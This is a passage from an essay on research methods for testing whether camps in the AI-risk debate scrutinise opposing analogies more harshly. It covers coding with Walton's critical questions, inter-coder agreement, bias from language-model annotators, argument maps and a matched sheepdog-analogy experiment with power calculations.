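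The coders would then restore the replies and list everyone who took part in the discussion after the analogy appeared. They would record whether each person objected or stayed silent. They can classify the objections using Walton's three critical questions for testing an argument from analogy. The examples come from exchanges described earlier.

| Walton's question, paraphrased | An objection of this kind |
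|---|---|
| Do the two cases differ in a way that undermines the similarity? | Developers train AI on human writing, and nobody makes a chimpanzee that way |
| Is the conclusion right even in the source case? | Programmers spent years fixing software before 2000, so the quiet outcome doesn't show that the warnings were baseless |
| Does another similar case lead to a different conclusion? | People also raise golden retrievers, which are usually gentle |

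Walton's wording of the third question implies that the other case must resemble the source, but in his diagram it resembles the target. Coders should follow the diagram, because someone who responds to a comparison between AI and aliens by bringing up spam filters is offering a rival analogy for AI, even though spam filters don't resemble aliens.

For the first question, coders also have to decide whether the difference is relevant, which they could test by imagining the analogy with the difference removed. LeCun's spam filter comparison would be no more convincing if spam came by telephone, so the medium is irrelevant. The harm one missed message can do is relevant, because the conclusion would look weaker if a single message could ruin the recipient.

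An objection can also defeat only part of an argument. Walton discusses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's analogy for abortion, in which music lovers kidnap you and connect your kidneys to a dying violinist for nine months. The kidnapped person did nothing to cause this, so Walton thinks the analogy applies only where the woman had no choice about becoming pregnant, as in cases of rape. This objection greatly narrows the conclusion but doesn't refute it. A study of AI analogies should record whether an objector rejects an inference or only limits it. Otherwise, a camp that adds small caveats to its own analogies and rejects its opponents' outright will appear to treat both alike.

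The same example shows that Walton's categories won't eliminate disagreement. He says readers would most naturally raise his second question, whether the conclusion is right in the source case. But his reason is that the violinist is a stranger while a woman and her fetus are arguably related. That is a difference between the cases, so it seems to belong under the first question.

### Testing people by their own objections

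So far the coding would yield a scrutiny gap and, if neutral judges assess the analogies, a baseline to compare it with. The next step is closer to the definition of a double standard because it checks each person's objections against the analogies that person accepts. Someone rewrites each objection as a general rule, and coders apply the rule to every analogy the objector used approvingly.

Suppose a skeptic makes five objections and relies on four analogies, which gives 20 combinations to check. The coders decide that the objection applies with equal force in eight of them. If the skeptic acknowledges the weakness in two of the eight and ignores it in six, the inconsistency rate is 75%. The coders can then add up these counts across everyone in a camp.

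The result depends on how broadly the rules are worded. Cotra's objection to Google Maps could become the rule "a source is a poor guide to AI if it came about in a different way", which also counts against comparing AI to a chimpanzee. A narrower version, "a source is a poor guide to AI if programmers wrote it line by line", would not count against the chimpanzee comparison. The person who writes the rules shouldn't know which analogies the objector likes, because they could then choose the wording that produces the result they expect.

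The coders who judge the objections shouldn't know the objector's camp either. Removing names is easy, but people pick up other clues. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that the sentiment news articles expressed toward politicians such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump affected how left- or right-wing the articles seemed to human experts and language models. Praise for Eliezer Yudkowsky could similarly affect which camp a coder thinks an objector belongs to. An assistant could paraphrase each objection in neutral language, but an attack on an alarming analogy would still suggest that a skeptic wrote it. The coders could therefore guess the objector's camp after each judgment, so that the researchers can check whether coders were harsher on objectors they took for skeptics.

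### How well coders agree

Two coders who know nothing about the subject will still agree on many items by chance, especially if most items belong in the same category. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

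Suppose that two coders read 200 objections and each marks 40 (20%) as naming a relevant disanalogy. They agree on 170 (85%). If each had marked 20% at random, both would have said yes to 4% of the objections (0.2 × 0.2) and no to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would have agreed on 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the coders were a little over halfway between the two. Both coders marked 25 of the objections as relevant, and each marked another 15 that the other rejected. So when one coder found a relevant disanalogy, the other agreed only 62.5% of the time, well below the overall agreement rate of 85%.

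Visser and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.723 with two trained coders, who used a decision tree to choose among 60 types of argument. They report that another team got only 0.1 from coders with minimal training, and 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. *LPAttack* (2022) is especially relevant because it codes how an objection attacks an argument. Annotators could represent 45 of the 50 attacks they tried using its scheme.

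| Source | What the coders did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Visser and colleagues | Classified arguments that others had already marked | Kappa 0.723 |
| *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* | Classified relations between statements in essays | Kappa 0.68 |
| *LPAttack* | Coded the logic of each part of an exchange | Kappa 0.63 |
| *LPAttack* | Coded the logic of a whole exchange | Kappa 0.49 |
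| Lindahl and colleagues | Found the arguments themselves | Overlap of 0.26 for conclusions (not a kappa) |

Agreement was lowest when the coders had to find the arguments themselves, and a study of unchallenged analogies would have to include that step. The figure of 0.723 is also almost no evidence about analogies, because Visser and colleagues calculated it from about a tenth of the arguments, and a random sample of that size would contain about one analogy.

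Kappa is also hard to interpret for rare categories. When Visser's coders sorted arguments into two groups, one with only about 2% of the arguments, they agreed 98% of the time but had a kappa of 0.658. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two coders agreed 98.99% of the time about a label that both rarely used, but their kappa was nearly zero. So before starting the full study, researchers should measure agreement on passages rich in analogies.

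Coding can still detect large differences when coders don't fully agree. Visser and colleagues found that accusations of bias and other personal attacks made up 15% of Trump's arguments and 7% of Clinton's. If coders make random errors at the same rate for both kinds of analogy, they will usually make a real scrutiny gap look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on the kind of analogy are a bigger problem, because they can create a gap where none exists.

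### Language models as coders

A language model could code thousands of threads, far more than a human team could read. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models classified arguments better than Llama and DeepSeek models, but calls it an open question how closely language models can reproduce human coding of the relations between arguments. For measuring double standards, a model's average accuracy matters less than whether it makes more mistakes about one kind of analogy than another.

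Suppose that people challenge 40% of alarming analogies and 40% of reassuring ones. A model detects 90% of the objections to alarming analogies but only 75% of the objections to reassuring ones, perhaps because the latter are more technical, and it has no false positives. The measured challenge rates will be 36% and 30%, a gap of 6 points even though the true rates are equal. If the text contains equal numbers of each kind of analogy, the model classifies 93% of them correctly.

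The same model could also hide a real difference between the camps. In the invented example at the start, the scrutiny gaps were 40 points for pessimists and 25 for skeptics. With this model as the coder, pessimists would appear to challenge 45% of reassuring analogies and 18% of alarming ones, a gap of 27 points. Skeptics would appear to challenge about 19% of reassuring analogies and 45% of alarming ones, a gap of 26 points.

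*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used a simulated drug trial to show that more accurate coders can produce worse estimates. The true effect of the drug on side effects was 1.0. A coder who made random errors and was right 85% of the time produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time, but one missed more side effects in patients who took the drug and the other missed more in patients who didn't. Their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true effect.

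Yang and Wang also had language models recode texts from published studies. In a trial of a literacy program, the estimated effect on students' essays was 0.44 with human grades and between 0.19 and 0.35 with grades from eight models. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades didn't produce the estimate closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian state television, coding by some models reproduced the finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news, while coding by others suggested that officials were more likely to get blamed for bad news. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but researchers would still have to check which texts they miscode.

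Researchers who can choose the model and the instructions after seeing the results have even more room for error. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that a free choice of both made it possible to reach a wrong conclusion on 96.3% of the questions tested, and to get the direction of an effect wrong on 54.4%. With only the best models, the figures were 66.5% and 13.7%. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in a replication of 37 coding tasks from published social science, a few rewordings of the instructions could make any result statistically significant. A pessimist and a skeptic could code the same debate with the same model and each find that the other camp was worse. To prevent this, they would need to agree on the model and the exact instructions in advance.

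Using several models helps less than using several people. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) cites research showing that language models often share political tendencies, so three models that agree may be making the same mistake. It is unclear whether they share a tendency about AI risk, but the companies that train them have taken public positions on it. Models can also fail in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that some failures make opinions look more moderate than they are, and that a researcher who switches models halfway through a project may reverse the conclusion by accident. A model that softens strong language might record the rejection of an analogy as a caveat.

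Human coding of a random sample can reveal such errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues for this because even a model with 95% accuracy can badly distort a result if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to allow for both random and systematic errors in their analysis. In the example, researchers who know the two detection rates can divide 36% by 0.9 and 30% by 0.75 to get the true rate of 40% in both cases.

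The sample has to be large, though. If people check 100 real objections of each kind, the estimated detection rates will have margins of error of about 6 and 8.5 points. The corrected challenge rates could then range from about 38% to 43% for alarming analogies and from 36% to 45% for reassuring ones. These ranges overlap, so the 6-point difference may be an illusion, but they don't rule out a real difference of about the same size.

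### What a map adds

Coding produces a list of objections but doesn't show how they bear on a person's other arguments. An argument map shows this better because it diagrams claims with the reasons for them and the objections to them. Walton's diagrams show an analogy and a rival analogy together, and mark the one that supports the conclusion with a plus sign and the one that opposes it with a minus sign.

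*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map of the disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and its software can work with probability estimates. One part uses analogies with human evolution, human culture, the human brain, the history of AI and current machine learning to estimate how hard it will be to keep improving AI once it reaches roughly human level. If improvement is easy then, AI could become far more capable very quickly.

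The map separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether a claim about the source is true, and how much evidence it gives about AI. Suppose someone points out that our ancestors' intelligence grew unusually fast, and suppose we would have an 80% chance of finding this if improving AI is going to be easy and a 40% chance if it is going to be hard. Someone who previously thought it 50% likely that improving AI will be easy should now think it 67% likely.

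One critic argues that evolution is a poor guide to engineering, so the 80% should be only 48%, which lowers the conclusion to 55%. A second critic accepts the original figures but is only 70% sure that our ancestors' intelligence really grew so fast, which lowers it to 54%. (All these numbers are invented.) The two objections lower the conclusion by almost the same amount and would be equal in a simple count. But the second objection applies only to this analogy, while the first critic should also be wary of arguments from the human brain, because evolution produced it.

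The part of the map about the brain is a good test for double standards. Blind people can learn to navigate by echo, apparently using brain regions that normally handle vision, which suggests that intelligence relies on a simple general method that developers could scale up. But different brain regions have different functions and lie in much the same places in everyone, which suggests that no such method exists. Someone might dismiss the first argument because brains aren't computers and then rely on the second. The map shows that both arguments depend on the same link from brains to AI, so the objection removes both.

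Researchers would need to change the map before using it to measure double standards. It is organized by claims, so they would have to add who made each objection and who stayed silent. Its section on analogies deals with how fast AI might improve, so the golden retriever and spam filter analogies have no obvious place in it. The calculation also treats the analogies as independent evidence, but the evolution and brain analogies clearly overlap, so anyone who accepts both may count the same evidence twice.

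People can also disagree about where on the map a remark belongs. When Yudkowsky commented on GPT-3 writing a working app, the map's creators took him to mean that AI can improve quickly with small changes or more computing power. One reader thought he meant that a single simple program could learn many skills without anyone building a separate module for each. The creators largely accepted this reading and replied that it led to the same conclusion. But an objection to one reading might not apply to the other. Two people should therefore place each objection on the map independently, and the researchers should report how often the two chose the same link.

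## How a matched experiment could test each camp

Suppose coders find that pessimists challenge 60% of reassuring analogies and 20% of alarming ones. Skeptics will call this a double standard, and pessimists will reply that the reassuring analogies were worse. More careful coding can't settle the argument, because real debates don't contain pairs of analogies that differ only in their conclusions, and neutral judges may disagree about which analogies are better.

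Researchers can write two versions of each analogy with opposite conclusions and randomly assign each participant one to read. Pessimists who read the alarming version will then differ only by chance from pessimists who read the reassuring one. If the two versions are equally good, any difference in the pessimists' ratings larger than chance would explain must be a reaction to the conclusion, as in the experiments on capital punishment.

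### Two arguments about sheepdogs

A few weeks before the test, participants would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers could then sort them into camps without reminding them of their views just before the test. In the test, participants would read one version of each analogy, rate from 0 to 10 how strongly it supports its conclusion, and name the most serious relevant disanalogy or say there isn't one. A rating below 5 could count as a challenge.

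Participants rate the argument, not the danger from AI. Ditto and colleagues point out that when people judge the quality of information instead of its conclusion, uneven ratings are less plausibly explained by rational factors such as different prior expectations.

Here is a possible pair. The reassuring version is:

> People bred sheepdogs by choosing the ones that worked best with sheep. Many of these dogs now live in towns, where they are gentle with children. Developers shape AI similarly, by rewarding good behavior in training. So a powerful AI will probably behave well in situations unlike its training.

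The alarming version is:

> People bred sheepdogs by choosing the ones that worked best with sheep. Many of these dogs now live in towns, where they run after passing cars. Developers shape AI in a similar way, by rewarding good behavior in training. So a powerful AI will probably behave badly in situations unlike its training.

The versions are each 52 words long and differ in only five words. Many sheepdogs are gentle with children and many chase cars, so the researchers don't have to invent any evidence.

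The match still isn't perfect. Sheepdogs probably chase cars because people bred them to chase sheep, while their gentleness with children may come more from how their families raised them. A participant who knows about dogs could therefore reasonably find the alarming version stronger.

Some differences between dogs and AI also matter for only one version. A dog is less capable than its owner, so its good behavior may tell us little about an AI that nobody could restrain. This weakens the reassuring version. Developers can adjust an AI's internal connections when it misbehaves, which nobody can do to a dog, and this weakens the alarming version. The two differences may not weaken their respective versions equally.

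### Why a small mismatch matters

Suppose neutral judges would challenge the reassuring versions 10 points more often than the alarming ones, and partisanship adds 25 points to each camp's scrutiny gap. The pessimists' gap would then be 35 points and the skeptics' gap 15. The camps are equally partisan, but the wording makes pessimists look 20 points worse.

The mismatch raises one camp's gap and lowers the other's, so it counts twice. Only the sum of the gaps stays the same, as in the worked example at the start.

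Using many pairs would reduce the error from mismatches within pairs. If the mismatches have a standard deviation of 10 points and are as likely to go one way as the other, the average over 20 pairs will typically be off by about 2.2 points, and the comparison between the camps by about 4.5. But the mismatches won't average out if the people who write the pairs favor one side, even unintentionally.

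### How many judgments the test needs

The experiment has four cells, one for each combination of camp and version. Suppose each cell contains *n* independent judgments and people challenge the analogy in about half of them. Each challenge rate then has a variance of 0.25/*n*. The difference between the two camps' gaps depends on all four rates, so their variances add up to 1/*n*. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is therefore 1/√*n*.

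Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one of the size they care about (80% power). The real difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For a difference of 20 points,

0.20 = 2.8/√*n*, so *n* = (2.8/0.20)² = 196.

That makes 784 judgments in all. Detecting a 20-point gap within one camp takes half as many judgments per cell, or 98, because it involves only two challenge rates.

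The true difference between the camps may well be less than 20 points, as it probably was between liberals and conservatives in most of the political experiments. A study with 784 judgments would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and researchers would need 3,136 judgments to raise that to 80%. Even if the smaller study found no difference, its margin of error would be 14 points either way, so it couldn't show that the camps were equally biased.

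Researchers could also measure the mismatch by giving both versions to people in neither camp, then correct for it. But the neutral group's ratings also contain chance errors, which count twice as well. Detecting a 20-point difference after this correction would take at least 3,136 judgments, half of them from neutral participants. Writing well-matched pairs takes much less effort.

### Several ratings from one person

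If each person gave one rating, the basic version of the study would need 392 pessimists and 392 skeptics. FRI's tournament had only about 30 AI specialists, so researchers who want to test experts would have to ask each one for several ratings.

One person's ratings aren't independent. Somebody who is hard to please will rate most analogies low, so their eighth rating adds less information than a first rating from someone new. If the 22 participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration had each judged 36 analogies, they would have produced 792 judgments, but each camp would still have had only 11 members, and one unusually partisan member could have noticeably changed its average.

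The standard correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. In the study of political rigidity, *ρ* was about 0.25. If *ρ* were the same here and each person rated eight analogies of the same kind, the multiplier would be 2.75, and the experiment would need about 270 people instead of 98 (784 divided by eight).

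A better design would give each person four alarming and four reassuring analogies, all from different pairs. Subtracting each person's challenge rate for one kind from their rate for the other would mostly cancel out their general harshness. It wouldn't cancel out differences in partisanship, so the number of people would still matter. The design would also estimate each person's gap, but with a standard error of about 35 points, which is far too imprecise to accuse any individual of a double standard. With enough people, though, these estimates could show whether a few members account for most of a camp's average gap.

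### When one conclusion is harder to believe

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to experiments that describe identical methods as reaching opposite conclusions. They argue that switching the conclusion changes people's motivation and also other things that affect their reasoning. A pessimist could give the reassuring sheepdog argument a low rating because its conclusion helps the other camp, or because they already considered that conclusion unlikely.

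In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan proposes an experimental design meant to distinguish politically motivated reasoning from a Bayesian search for the truth. For AI, researchers could make the two easier to tell apart by using conclusions that both camps find about equally likely. For example, FRI's pessimists and skeptics gave median chances of 40% and 30% to a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years.

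In the earlier Bayesian example, the two camps' gaps added up to 51 points with forecasts of 90% and 10%, but the same calculation gives about 6 points with forecasts of 40% and 30%. A much larger sum for analogies about the next thousand years would therefore need another explanation. A small sum would be harder to interpret, because people may care less about winning an argument about the year 3000.

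### Who takes part and what they guess

People who argue about AI have often read about experiments on bias, so a participant who sees a tidy argument about sheepdogs may guess that another participant is reading a matching argument for the opposite conclusion, and answer more fairly than usual. To make this less likely, researchers could include analogies about other subjects and avoid famous AI analogies, such as the chimpanzee, on which many experts have already taken a position. They could also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing.

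If participants who guessed the experiment's purpose still judged matched analogies differently depending on which side the analogies supported, that would be strong evidence of a double standard, because those participants had a reason to hide it. Equal treatment would show only that they can be even-handed when they think someone is checking. A camp whose members guessed the purpose more often would therefore look fairer than it is.

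Random assignment also doesn't make the participants typical of their camps. Skeptics who think the subject is a waste of time probably won't volunteer to read 20 arguments about it. Researchers could list people who have publicly argued for each side, invite a random selection and report how many in each camp replied. Even then, the results might not apply to those who refused.

### Letting both camps approve the materials

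The camp that does worse could complain that the other side's version of the sheepdog argument was better, so both camps should approve every pair of arguments before anyone collects data. Each camp could write half of the pairs and veto any of the other's with a written reason. They should also agree on what counts as a challenge and on the smallest difference between the gaps that would matter.

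Scholars who have worked with their opponents recommend this kind of preparation. One of the 29 scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said that the teams "had to all agree up front what a good project looked like", which spared them an argument about the data afterwards. Others recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analyzed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which condition was which. Arbiters also said that the teams, working without their opponents, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results.

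These scholars' answers also suggest why the camps should write down their predictions. None said the results had supported their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. The survey probably makes such projects look easier than they are, because nobody who had abandoned one replied.

A camp could use vetoes to remove the pairs on which it is most likely to show a double standard. Vetoes may also leave very little material, as the rivals who studied political rigidity found. A study that needs 20 pairs should probably start with many more.

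A language model could help with the drafting. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models in a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. People overestimate the share of rare things in general, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones. The researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own society.

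Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that people notice and remember minorities because they are rare in everyday life. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) had objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that the evidence for an extra social effect came from a single experiment, in which White Americans estimated the proportions of Black and White faces.

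Members of both camps joined the project. The team used language models to extract and organize the competing claims, identify the central disagreements, and draft possible experiments. People then refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and overestimated it more when the group was also a minority where they lived. This supports the claim that Gayet and colleagues had doubted. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

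Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the project with one that had no AI assistance, so the convergence may have come more from the experiments than from the models. They also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That is easier to accept in a dispute about faces than in one about AI, where either camp could suspect that the model is biased toward its developer's position. A model could still generate a hundred pairs of analogies, as long as both camps choose which to use.

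### What each result would mean

To help separate the explanations, the researchers could also require a random half of the participants to judge every analogy and let the other half skip any they chose, as people do in real debates.

| Explanation of uneven scrutiny in real debates | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| One side's analogies are worse | Little or no gap, whether or not people can skip |
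| People have limited time or see unequal stakes | A gap among those who can skip, which shrinks or disappears among those who can't |
| A camp applies one consistent rule | Little or no gap, with members naming much the same disanalogies in both versions |
| People doubt implausible conclusions | A gap that grows with the strength of their forecasts and nearly disappears when both camps find the conclusion about equally likely |
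| People favor their own side | A gap that remains even then, with members raising an objection to one version that applies equally to the other |

The last two rows would be the hardest to tell apart because, as Little showed, different starting beliefs can look the same as wishful thinking. Those beliefs needn't be about catastrophe. A pessimist who has read many bad reassuring analogies may expect the next one to be bad too, even if it concerns the year 3000. Researchers could test for this by asking participants, before they read anything, how often they expect each kind of analogy to be sound.
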